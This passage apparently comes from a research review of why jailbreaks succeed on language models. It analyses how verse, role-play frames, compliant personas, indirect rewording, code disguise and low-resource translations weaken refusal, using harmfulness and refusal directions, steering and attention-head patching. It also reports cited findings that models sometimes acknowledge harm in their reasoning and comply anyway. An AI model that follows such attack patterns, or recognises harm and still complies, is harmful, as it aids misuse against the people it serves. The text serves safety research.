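Comparing $\Delta E$ for harmful and harmless prompts shows whether the MLP responds specifically to harm. Suppose an MLP adds 3 units of refusal evidence for harmful prose and 0.5 for harmless prose, but 0.5 for both kinds of poem. This would mean the MLP no longer responds to harm in verse. If a probe could still detect harm in the attention output, the result would favour the recognised-but-not-refused account. If the attention output no longer distinguished harmful from harmless poems, the missed-harm account would be more likely.

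### Poetic form or changed vocabulary?

The Qwen study also tested which features of a poem matter by removing poetic devices one at a time and in combination. Removing a single device changed about 16% of the safety labels. Replacing explicit vocabulary mattered more than rhyme, and the team concludes that poems work through a combination of irregular style and milder wording.

The 16% figure needs a baseline, because a model that samples its words at random can answer a poem once and refuse it the next time. If the chance of a harmful reply is $p$, two independent replies to the same poem get different labels with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 16% when $p$ is about 0.09, and 50% when $p$ is 0.5. So 16% of labels could change even if the device had no effect, unless the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

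The finding about vocabulary makes it harder to attribute the rise in compliance to verse itself. A poem that avoids naming the harmful act differs from the prose request in both form and wording. Poems may also contain fewer direct commands, and *Mood Matters* identifies such commands as a cue for refusal. Many poems also use a fictional setting. An ordinary comparison of prose with verse measures the combined effect of these changes.

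Better evidence exists on the effect of milder wording alone. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, none in verse. Gemma-4-31B complied at least once in eight tries with 12 of the requests in their bluntest wording and 340 in their most indirect. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same.

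Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in softer wording. For these requests, the projection of the model's activations onto a harmfulness direction was lower in the softer wording, by 3.8 times its standard deviation among ordinary harmless prompts. The projection onto the refusal direction also fell. If poems use similarly indirect wording, both projections should fall for them too, even if rhyme and metre have no effect.

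Kwon found that alarming words barely affect how a model treats harmful prompts, which seems to conflict with the earlier result. But a request can state a harmful aim plainly without using any word from a list of alarming ones. The two results are compatible if the model's treatment depends on how directly the request expresses its aim rather than on particular words. They also come from models of very different sizes.

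To separate wording from verse, researchers could write each request in four versions: prose and verse, each with explicit and indirect wording. Let $H(v, w)$ be the average harmfulness projection, with $v = 1$ for verse and $w = 1$ for indirect wording. The total change then splits into three parts:

$$H(1,1) - H(0,0) = \underbrace{H(1,0) - H(0,0)}_{\text{verse}} + \underbrace{H(0,1) - H(0,0)}_{\text{wording}} + \text{interaction}$$

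The interaction between verse and indirect wording is the change their combination adds beyond their separate effects. Suppose the readings are 3 for explicit prose, 2.8 for explicit verse, 1.2 for indirect prose and 0.5 for indirect verse. The total drop is 2.5, of which verse alone accounts for 0.2, indirect wording alone for 1.8, and the interaction for 0.5. Someone who measured only explicit prose and indirect verse might attribute the whole drop to poetry. Researchers would also need harmless requests in the same four versions, and prompts of similar length.

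### Poems along the harmfulness and refusal directions

No published study appears to have projected harmful requests written as poems or in other literary registers onto both a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Doing so would be the most direct test of the three accounts.

The closest measurement comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They tested 26 types of attack on 352 harmful prompts, mainly using four older models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The "poems" attack caused one of the largest drops in the cosine between the model's activation and a harmfulness direction. They built that direction by comparing each harmful question with a harmless version that kept most of its words and sentence structure.

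But in these prompts the harmful request is still in prose, among harmless writing tasks that mostly ask for verse. The drop therefore can't show how a model represents a harmful request written as a poem.

The drop may also have been so large because of where it was measured. Ball and colleagues measured activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to a harmless task in their example of this type. The activation there may mostly reflect that task, even if the model represented the harm clearly a few sentences earlier. The only other type with a comparably large drop also mixes the harmful request with unrelated tasks and ends with a harmless one. When the researchers used a direction built from all the tokens, the drops were generally smaller, except in one model. They also measured cosine similarity, which extra content can lower even if the projection onto the harmfulness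 direction stays the same.

Attacks that lowered the harm signal more were not reliably more successful. In Vicuna 13B, the "poems" type succeeded on 33% of the requests, while the most successful type reached 97%. Ball and colleagues conclude that a weaker harm signal is an important part of many attacks but not the only one.

They also tested this by steering. For each type of attack, they averaged the difference between activations with and without the attack, then subtracted the resulting vector from the model's activations while it processed attacks that had previously succeeded. Subtracting the "poems" vector lowered the average success rate from 100% to between 0% and 4% in the four models, while a random vector of the same length lowered it only to between 57% and 71%. The "poems" vector also worked against attacks that did not involve verse, so its effect is not specific to poetry.

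This experiment does not show that the models originally failed to refuse because they lost the harm signal. In three of the four models, the attack vectors pointed partly away from the harmfulness direction, so subtracting an attack vector also added harmfulness. The team had already shown that adding harmfulness makes models refuse even harmless questions. When they removed the harmfulness component from all the attack vectors, steering became much less effective in most models. In Vicuna 13B, attacks still succeeded 48% of the time on average after steering, up from 2% with the complete vectors. In MPT 7B, the rate rose only from 5% to 7%, so that model's refusals must have depended mostly on something else in the vectors.

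Researchers also can't infer the result for poems from other changes of style. Chua and colleagues measured three other kinds of attack along the harmfulness and refusal directions and found a different pattern for each. Role-play prompts lowered refusal but left harmfulness intact, prompts rewritten by another language model lowered harmfulness while still activating refusal, and requests presented as code lowered both. Different poems might also produce different patterns, depending on how plainly each one states its aim.

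The Qwen team leaves to later work the search for a direction that represents poetic style. If they found one, they could reduce it in the model's activations on harmful poems and see whether the model refused more often. Researchers could build such a direction from the difference between activations on harmless poems and on harmless prose of equal length, so that harm would not contribute to it.

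Researchers should then measure the cosine between the style direction and the harmfulness direction. If the cosine were −0.3 and verse moved an activation by 5 units along the style direction, the harmfulness projection would fall by 1.5 for harmful and harmless poems alike. Removing the style component would raise both projections by the same amount. If the model then began refusing the harmful poems, that would be evidence about poetic style only if it still answered the harmless ones.

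## Do fiction and role-play hide the harm or weaken the response to it?

A poem usually rewords a request, which can remove the words that marked it as harmful. Fiction and role-play can keep those words and change only the text around them, called a frame, for example by giving the model a character to play, a situation and instructions about the reply. The model can then miss the harm only by interpreting the same words differently.

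Tokens can't attend to later text, so only the part of a frame that comes before the request can change the activations at the request tokens. The part after the request can still affect the activations at the assistant-start tokens.

### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) pairs harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench with harmless versions that keep the topic, grammatical form and output format but drop the harmful aim. The researchers gave both versions to four open models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, first alone and then word for word inside each of four frames. All four frames were professional role-plays in which an expert writes a report, so the results apply more to role-play than to storytelling.

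The frames nearly eliminated refusal. Without a frame, the models refused 41% to 99% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With a frame, they refused 0% to 10%, averaged over the four frames.

To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers averaged the activations over the request tokens, and separately over the assistant-start tokens. They then subtracted the average for the harmless twins from the average for the harmful requests. Let $r$ be this difference for the plain requests and $\delta$ the difference for the framed ones. Their score is

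$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

Chowdhury and colleagues also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The score is the share of the plain gap that remains under the frame, measured along the plain gap's direction. It is 1 if the frame leaves the gap unchanged and 0 if nothing remains along that direction. They call it harmfulness retention at the request tokens and refusal transfer at the assistant-start tokens.

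A score can be low because the framed gap is shorter than the plain gap or because it points in a different direction. Suppose the plain gap is (3, 4), which has length 5. A framed gap of (1, 0.5) scores (3 + 2)/25 = 0.2, mainly because its length is only about 1.1. A framed gap of (4, −1.75) also scores (12 − 7)/25 = 0.2, but it is about 4.4 long and has mostly turned away from the original direction.

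The table gives the AdvBench scores, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. It covers only harmful requests that the model refused in plain wording, grouped by whether it still refused them inside the frame.

| Model | Request tokens, refusal lost | Request tokens, refusal kept | Assistant start, refusal lost | Assistant start, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
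| Gemma-2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | none refused | 0.07 | none refused |

When a frame removed refusal, most of the gap remained at the request tokens but little remained at the assistant-start tokens. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores. It also appeared in Llama-3.1 70B with one of the frames, and in three of the smaller models with automatically written role-play prompts. The researchers call it "safety-relay attenuation", based on the idea that some link relays information about harm from the request to the decision to refuse. Chua and colleagues similarly found that role-play prompts reduced refusal but left harmfulness intact.

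### What the two scores can show

The high scores at the request tokens are not very surprising, because a harmful request and its twin contain different words, and the frame leaves those words in place. Their activations would probably differ there even in a model that represented the whole scenario as harmless. The scores are also poor predictors of whether the model refuses. They are slightly higher for refused requests in Llama and slightly lower in Gemma and Qwen2.5. This is consistent with refusal failing at a later stage, but also with the gap mostly reflecting vocabulary.

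The result may not apply to reworded requests, because rewording can remove the words that produced the gap at the request tokens. Chowdhury and colleagues' frames left those words in place. When Karne phrased harmful requests more indirectly, their projections onto both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction fell.

The low scores at the assistant-start tokens are also hard to interpret. In plain wording, the models refused these harmful requests and answered most of the harmless twins, so the plain gap at those tokens reflects a difference in refusal as well as in harm. Once a frame makes the model answer both, the refusal part of the gap should disappear whatever the cause. A low score therefore shows little more than that the model stopped refusing.

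For requests that the model still refused, the score is only 0.26 to 0.30, compared with 1 without the frame, even though the model still treats these requests and their twins differently. In Llama, the score falls from 1 to 0.30 when the model still refuses and to 0.14 when it doesn't, so about four fifths of the fall occurs even when refusal holds. A weakened gap therefore does not by itself stop a model from refusing. Either a small remaining gap is enough for refusal, or refusal inside a frame partly uses another direction, which this score doesn't measure.

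The difference between requests that lost refusal and those that kept it seems to be real. Under some frames the models still refused only a handful of requests, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded those frames, and when they measured every group against one common reference gap. In all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and frame where they could compare the two groups, the gap had shrunk more for requests that lost refusal. The gap's direction had turned further for those requests in only 13 of the 20.

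Averages also can't show how much information about harm is left. If the harmful and harmless averages are 5 apart and a frame narrows the gap to 0.5, a probe can still separate the two groups perfectly as long as prompts within each group vary by much less than 0.5. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the size of a contrast, not how much of the harm signal someone could recover.

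For Llama and both Qwen models, the plain prompts came with a short system message (a general instruction that precedes the user's turn), but the framed prompts did not, so the scores for those models reflect both the frame and the missing message. Gemma's chat template does not accept system messages, so neither set of its prompts had one, and its scores show the same pattern. The missing message is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though it may have changed the exact values in the other three models.

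### Instructions placed after the request

A second experiment from the same study gives stronger evidence that framing weakens the response to harm, and it does not use a probe or direction. Chowdhury and colleagues divided each frame into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions after the request. They tested all eight combinations of these parts, this time with the same system message throughout.

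Each part of the frame had only a modest effect alone. Averaged over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the harmful compliance rate was 14% with no frame, 4 to 13 percentage points higher with a single part, and 80% with the whole frame. Across all four models, adding the closing instructions to a prompt that already had the scenario raised the rate by 54 points.

The two prompts are identical up to the end of the request, so the model's activations at the request tokens, including how it represents the request there, are identical too. The closing instructions can only have changed activations at later tokens. In many cases, the same activations at the request tokens led to a refusal when the closing instructions were absent.

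This rules out the simplest version of the missed-harm account for that step, in which the model does not detect the harm while reading the request. A subtler version remains possible, in which the model forms its judgement at the later tokens and concludes there that a request with alarming content is acceptable in its context. Testing that would require a measure of judged harm that does not also measure refusal, such as the question Zhao and colleagues attached to requests in their reply inversion test.

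The size of the 54-point rise depends on labels assigned by a language model, which marked about 16% of the replies in this experiment as uncertain. If the researchers relabelled all of these, and every reply that was neither a refusal nor harmful, in the way least favourable to the finding, the rise would still be 18 points.

### Bringing refusal back

Chowdhury and colleagues also tried to restore refusal by editing activations at the assistant-start tokens. In their first test, they added $r - \delta$, the part of the gap that the frame had removed. This vector excludes any shift that the frame causes equally in harmful requests and their twins.

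In the best settings, Llama's refusal of harmful requests rose to 100% with every frame. For Qwen3, the best edit raised refusal by 99 or 100 points with some frames but by only 0.2 points with another.

These figures come from a search over many layers and strengths, and the researchers used the same requests to build the vector and to test it. The best settings also added 1.5 to 3 times the amount that the frame had removed. The researchers made this edit only to harmful requests, so the test does not show whether the models would also have refused the harmless twins. They treat the test as an exploratory way to find layers where an edit can influence refusal.

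The next test included the harmless twins. The researchers computed the vector by which the scenario shifts the average activation of harmful requests, then steered the models in the opposite direction while they processed the framed prompts. They tested the vector on a separate set of requests. In Gemma, harmful compliance fell by 72 points, but refusal of harmless requests rose by 87 points, so the edited model refused nearly everything. In Llama, harmful compliance fell by 55 points and refusal of harmless requests rose by 34. An edit that makes a model refuse harmless requests about as readily as harmful ones shows that activations at these tokens control refusal, but it provides little evidence about whether the model had detected the harm.

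Replacing the outputs of a few attention heads was far more selective. In Llama-3.1 8B, the researchers replaced the outputs of three layer-15 heads at the assistant-start tokens with their outputs for the same request without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56 points on 258 requests, while refusal of the harmless twins rose by only 0.4 points. Two random groups of three heads from the same layer did not lower harmful compliance. A third lowered it by 37 points, but that group included one of the three selected heads.

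Part of this selectivity may come from the method. Steering adds the same vector to every prompt, whereas replacement gives each request its own outputs from another run. In that run, the model was more likely to refuse the harmful requests and usually answered the harmless ones. The experiment may therefore restore a decision made in the other run instead of reviving harm information still present inside the frame. Giving the harmful request the outputs of its harmless twin would help separate these possibilities, because refusal should not return if it depends on the information about harm in the substituted outputs.

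The small change in harmless refusals also doesn't show that the edited model remained useful. Before the edit, the judge found useful help in only 14% of the model's replies to the framed twins, and 57% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. Most of the 258 requests had appeared in earlier analyses that could have influenced which layers the researchers examined.

The opposite replacement had a weaker effect. When the researchers put the heads' outputs from the run with the scenario into the run without it, harmful compliance rose by 20.5 points, which is the scenario's natural indirect effect through these heads. The heads have a larger effect when the rest of the scenario is present, so they are important to the loss of refusal in this frame but don't produce all of it alone.

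It is unclear what the heads respond to. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it. Moving head outputs between prompts that differed in this way changed harmful compliance by 44 to 59 points. But moving them between two wordings of the analysis instruction also changed it, by as much as 25 points, so the heads may be responding to phrasing more than to the distinction. The researchers also do not claim that the heads act through the gap that their score measures.

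### Is refusal downstream of persona?

Role-play can also weaken refusal by changing which character the model is playing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 characters and recorded the models' activations while they replied. For each model, they subtracted the average activation for these characters from the average for its ordinary replies. The result is a direction they call the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it measures how close the model is to its default character.

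The team then gave the models prompts that assign a persona likely to go along with a harmful request. Between 65% and 89% of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received the question alone. Steering towards the default character greatly reduced harmful replies, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The steered models mostly gave harmless answers instead. For example, when given an extremist persona and asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, the steered Llama suggested boycotts and reports to regulators rather than sabotage.

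Harmful compliance can therefore fall a lot while refusal changes little. A researcher who tracked only the refusal direction could miss much of a persona's effect, because the persona may change what kind of answer the model gives as well as whether it answers.

Lu and colleagues also tried an edit that acts only when a model strays from its default. If $\hat{a}$ is a unit vector along the axis and $\tau$ is a minimum value, they replace each activation $x$ with

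$$x' = x + \max(\tau - x \cdot \hat{a},\ 0)\,\hat{a}$$

With a minimum of 2, the method raises a projection of 0.5 to 2 and leaves a projection of 3 unchanged. Applying it in several adjacent layers cut harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60% in the two models for which the team reports this result, without lowering their overall performance on four ability tests.

Distance from the default character only partly explains the harmful answers. In a two-turn test, the models first answered an unrelated question in character and then received a harmful one. Characters further from the default tended to give more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But an angel and a demon were about equally far from the default, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

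Other work also suggests that which role a model plays matters more than whether it plays one. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models portray villains less faithfully than good characters, especially villains who are deceitful, manipulative or selfish, and attributes this to a conflict with safety training. A role can also make a model safer. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that assigning suitable roles to DeepSeek-V3 reduced its unsafe outputs on a jailbreak benchmark from 81.4% to 3.6%.

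In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) argue that the model still computes a refusal signal, but a compliant persona stops later layers from expressing it. That would be a clear case of a model recognising harm without refusing. They extracted a direction for the compliant persona by comparing two sets of prompts, one telling the model to be compliant and the other telling it the opposite. They then added this direction at layer 20 while the model read 313 harmful requests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 8B.

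| Edit | Refused | Answered | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% |
| Same, with refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% |
| Same, with persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Same, with persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
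| Same, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts late, after the model has computed refusal, because adding the refusal direction before the persona didn't restore refusal, while adding it afterwards partly did. But they inserted the persona at layer 20, so it could not have affected earlier layers, and the late effect is partly a result of this design. A role-play prompt is present from the first layer and could interfere much earlier.

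Removing the persona direction at layer 20 is also weaker evidence than the 96.8% suggests, because the researchers had only just added it there. Removing it at layer 22 is a better test, since its effects have by then passed through two layers. This restored most of the refusals, while removing a random direction restored none. The compliant persona can therefore suppress refusal through a specific direction, at least when researchers add it artificially. However, more than half of the steered Llama's replies were incoherent, so steering disrupted the model much more than an ordinary role-play prompt does. In Qwen2.5 7B, the persona had a smaller effect, reducing refusal from 69% to 32%.

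Zhong and Li conclude that the persona does not simply cancel the refusal direction, because the cosine between the two is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But a long enough vector can greatly reduce the refusal projection even when the cosine is this small. In the worked example, a plain harmful request has a refusal projection of 5, and the model refuses at 4 or above. Adding a vector of length 15 with a cosine of −0.18 would lower the projection by 2.7, to 2.3, and the model would comply. Ruling out cancellation would require measuring how far the persona lowers the refusal projection.

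The two studies of Llama-3.1 8B also found effects in different layers. Chowdhury and colleagues best restored refusal inside real frames by editing layers 10 to 15, which come before the layer where Zhong and Li added the persona. Chowdhury and colleagues' main search for influential attention and MLP outputs covered only layers 10 to 15, 27 and 28, so it could have missed an effect in layers 20 to 22. But when they replaced outputs to undo the persona part of a frame, harmful compliance fell by at most about 5 points. A persona direction can cause the late suppression that Zhong and Li found, but it remains to be shown that role-play prompts work this way.

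### Reasoning that acknowledges the harm

Chowdhury and colleagues report that Qin, Lian and colleagues, in *Knowing-but-doing* (2026), observed models complying with harmful role-play prompts even when the reasoning they wrote before replying acknowledged the safety risk. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed something similar in the o1 models with past-tense requests.

If a model writes that a request is dangerous and then fulfils it, that is direct evidence that it detected at least some of the harm and still didn't refuse. This evidence doesn't depend on choosing the right direction or layer, but it covers only the cases where the model writes such an acknowledgement. The written reasoning may also not reflect what determined the answer, and a model may mention risks routinely without treating the request as harmful.

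Reasoning gave little protection in Chowdhury and colleagues' tests. Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 97% of framed AdvBench requests with its reasoning mode off and 91% with it on. For framed HarmBench requests, the rate was 88% in both modes. The gap in internal scores was again large at the request tokens and small at the assistant-start tokens. The researchers measured these scores before the model had written any reasoning, so the scores can't show whether the harm signal grew stronger while it reasoned.

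## Do indirect wording and coded text keep the model from recognising harm?

Chowdhury and colleagues kept the harmful request word for word in their role-play tests. Indirect wording, code and translation replace or hide those words, so the model is less likely to recognise the harm.

### Persona, rewording and code in one model

Chua and colleagues tested three kinds of restyling on Llama-3.1-8B: persona framing, rewording by another language model, and disguise as code. They used only prompts that had succeeded, and measured the projections onto both directions at the usual tokens, before the reply began. They plot the projections without listing values, so the table gives only rough levels. The two directions are almost at right angles at layer 27.

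| Prompt | Harmfulness, layer 27 | Refusal, layer 27 | Harmfulness in other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | high | high | positive in layers 12–28 |
| Persona framing | high | low | positive in layers 12–28 |
| Reworded | below zero | high | negative in nearly all layers |
| Disguised as code | near the harmless level | near the harmless level | near zero throughout |

Persona framing fits the account in which the model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse. Disguising a request as code fits the account in which the model misses the harm, and the harm and refusal signals both disappear. Rewording fits neither account, because the harm signal disappears but the refusal signal is strong, and the model still complies.

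If a single refusal direction decided whether the model refuses, it should have refused these reworded requests. Their success also contradicts one of Chua and colleagues' summaries, that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. Their abstract is more accurate, since it describes attacks as suppressing either refusal or harmfulness. Perhaps refusal in Llama needs both signals, so that losing the harm signal is enough to prevent it. Or the measured direction may be only one of several that matter, as the refusal cones of Wollschläger and colleagues suggest. The plots can't settle this, because they show only the measured projections, not the effect of changing them. A direct test would add the lost harmfulness signal back to the reworded requests, and to harmless requests reworded in the same way.

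The harm reading is doubtful because the reworded requests score as less harmful than ordinary harmless prompts, and the effect is strongest in the first and last few layers. The model has done little processing by layer 4, so a strongly negative reading there probably reflects the words near the end of the prompt more than any evaluation of the request. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so this early contribution can persist into later layers.

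Phrasing could also explain the negative scores. Chua and colleagues built their directions from AdvBench commands and everyday chat prompts, and they suggest that the rewordings resemble educational questions. The comparison includes no harmless rewordings or harmless requests written as code, so it can't rule out this explanation.

Only the result for code clearly recurs in Qwen-2.5-7B, where these prompts again overlap with harmless ones. In one plot for Qwen, persona and reworded prompts have moderate to high projections on both directions. Yet the appendix describes the harmfulness of reworded prompts as negative in both models. This discrepancy may arise because the plot shows projections while the appendix shows cosines.

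In a separate test on JailbreakBench, rewording led to harmful compliance more often than code did, even though the coded requests had lost both signals. In Llama, the harmful compliance rate was 47% for rewording and 35% for code. In Qwen, it was 75% for rewording and 42% for code.

### Do different kinds of restyling share a mechanism?

*JailbreakLens* (2024) gives an early version of the idea that jailbreaks work by keeping the model from recognising harm. It reports that jailbreak prompts move a model's activations towards "safe" clusters. The same prompts also strengthen components that favour agreeing and weaken those that produce refusal, so the movement could reflect the change in response as much as a change in how harmful the model takes the request to be.

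Ball and colleagues compared their attack vectors, each the average change in activation caused by one kind of attack, to look for a common mechanism. The vectors were similar, with average cosines of 0.49 to 0.66 depending on the model. They were much less similar to a vector for happiness, and somewhat less similar to one for translating requests into Italian, a change that rarely defeated refusal. Subtracting any attack vector restored refusal against other kinds of attack. Even the vector from nonsense strings reduced the success of attacks written in ordinary language to zero in the three models they tested it on. Adding attack vectors to plain harmful requests made a model comply much more often than adding a random vector did.

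This is good evidence that the attacks have a common effect, but weaker evidence that they have a common cause. The model refuses the plain requests and answers many of the attacked ones, so every vector should contain some loss of refusal, however the attack produced it. Suppose one attack changes the activation by (−3, 3, 0) and another by (−3, 0, 3), where the first number is the loss of refusal and the others are effects specific to each attack. The cosine between them is 9/18 = 0.5, about the size that Ball and colleagues found. Subtracting either vector adds 3 units of refusal, which would counteract both attacks even if one hid the harm and the other didn't.

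The evidence that attacks suppress harmfulness is more specific. In plain harmful requests, the cosine with the harmfulness direction rose sharply towards the end of the prompt, but in successful attacks it was lower there. Steering with the attack vectors also restored refusal less well when their harmfulness component was removed. The difference was largest in Llama 2 13B, where removing the component raised the attacks' success rate after steering by 58 percentage points, though this was tested on only 37 prompts.

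However, removing the harmfulness component made the vectors only slightly less similar. Most of what they share therefore lies outside the measured harmfulness direction. It could reflect the loss of refusal, or just the extra instructions that most attacks add to a request. A vector built from harmless requests with and without those instructions would help distinguish the two explanations.

### The disagreement with Zhao and colleagues

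Zhao and colleagues found that even when the model answered harmful requests, they still registered as harmful at the last token of the request. Ball and colleagues found a weaker harm signal in successful attacks. Differences in method may explain much of this discrepancy.

Token position is the most likely reason. Ball and colleagues describe the token position they used both as the last instruction token and as the end-of-instruction token. If it was the template marker that closes the user's turn, they measured harmfulness where researchers usually measure refusal. This explanation fits their finding that, in most models, the drops were smaller with a direction built from all the tokens.

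The choice of layer may have added to the effect. Ball and colleagues mostly used layers about halfway through the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions largely coincide around layer 12 of 32, so a weaker refusal signal there would also look like a weaker harmfulness signal. But they mostly studied older models, in which the angle between the two directions may differ.

Prompt type can't fully explain the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues sorted plainly worded requests, but Ball and colleagues and Chua and colleagues both tested persona framing and still describe its effect on harmfulness differently. They may be using different baselines. Suppose a plain harmful request has a harmfulness projection of 3, the same request with a persona has 2, and harmless requests average 0.5. The persona has weakened the harm signal relative to the plain request, but most of the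 gap from harmless requests is still there. Measuring both tokens at several layers of one model, against both baselines, would show how much real disagreement remains.

### Reading a request and judging it

When coded or translated text produces a low harm reading, the model may have interpreted the request correctly without identifying it as harmful, or it may have failed to work out what the text said. Only the first is a safety failure in the usual sense, since a model that can't read a request can rarely give a useful harmful answer. A model may also decode the text only while writing its reply, so its activations at the end of the prompt would give a low harm reading even though it goes on to answer.

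In an exploratory appendix, Kwon applied a harm probe to many kinds of rewriting. The probe's harm reading stayed high for role-play and changes of tense but collapsed for heavy encodings that the model could not decode. Kwon describes this as the model failing to read the text. Kwon had predicted that this blind spot would shrink steadily as models got larger, but a test at three sizes refuted the prediction. The results for individual techniques couldn't be compared across models, and the appendix gives no figures.

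In Ball and colleagues' four susceptible models, two kinds of altered spelling got harmful answers to only 5% to 19% of requests, but safety training may not be the reason. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), which tested models on derogatory speech in Bangla, reports that apparent robustness to altered spelling can come from tokenizer failure instead of a real safety mechanism. Asking the model in a separate run to restate the request would show whether it can read the text.

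### Harmful requests in other languages

Translation offers better evidence than encoding because researchers have measured both behaviour and activations in many languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. Three models complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of the harmful prompts in English, but with 57% to 83% in Yoruba. Ablating the refusal direction found in English greatly increased compliance in the other languages, so refusal seems to depend on much the same direction in all of them. Directions found in German, Chinese and Thai also transferred to other languages.

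Wang and colleagues attribute the failures outside English to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured this with the silhouette score. For one activation, let $a$ be its average distance to others in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the other group. The score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The score approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap. English had the highest average in all three models. But the averages do not explain in which languages the models fail to refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba's harmful prompts form a compact group, which raises its score. The score also depends on distances in every dimension, including many unrelated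 to harm.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured harm along a single direction. They built it from ten high-resource languages (those with plenty of text on the web) and tested it in 23 languages. Averaged over three models, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages. They concluded that the models represent the harm but don't act on it.

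The researchers' own measurements suggest a less clear-cut answer. Harmful prompts had lower projections in low-resource languages, and the researchers had to add more of the direction to restore refusal. If the harmful average fell from 3 to 1.5 and the harmless average from 0.5 to 0, the gap would shrink from 2.5 to 1.5, or 60% of its original size. The AUC could still be nearly perfect if prompts within each group varied little. A model could therefore separate the prompts well but still partly miss the harm, because its harm signal would be too weak to trigger refusal.

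Aziz and colleagues also found that one or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language often improved a classifier's threshold considerably. This shows that usable information remains, but not that the model had a strong enough signal to refuse.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that Aziz and colleagues' harmless prompts were too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on translations into nine languages. One set of prompts paired AdvBench with Alpaca, and the other used XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble its harmful ones. (The paper describes XSTest's 200 harmful prompts as safe, presumably by mistake.) The table shows some of the AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B.

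| Language | AdvBench and Alpaca | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The results were similar in a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B. They show that a high AUC on easily separated prompts is poor evidence that a model still recognises harm after translation. But the model's concept of harm isn't necessarily weaker in those languages, because the test prompts were translations of the same English prompts that Balani and Panda used for training. A probe that had memorised the English examples would succeed only where the model represents a translation much like the original, so the collapse in Amharic could mean that the model can't read Amharic well.

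Poor translation may contribute to the drop in AUC, since many XSTest prompts depend on a word with two senses. Balani and Panda checked this by translating the prompts back into English. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same, yet the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by at most 0.04 in the other two. Translation quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, although the same system translated in both directions and could have reversed some of its own errors. The AUC also tended to fall more in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces. After Balani and Panda accounted for this splitting, a language's resource level no longer reliably predicted the drop, but with only nine languages they could not separate the effects of splitting and resource level.

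Other evidence suggests that models have trouble understanding some requests. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of goals in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Lower rates of harmful output coincided with more failures to produce a usable answer, not with more refusals. Compliance rates can hide this problem because a classifier that only checks for refusal may count a confused reply as compliance.

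Some models seem to recognise harm in several languages but still refuse unevenly across them. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in English and several Indic languages. At layer 11, the harm directions for English and the Indic languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90, and the change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly at right angles to them. However, the harm signal was weaker in the Indic languages, which may have contributed to the missing refusals.

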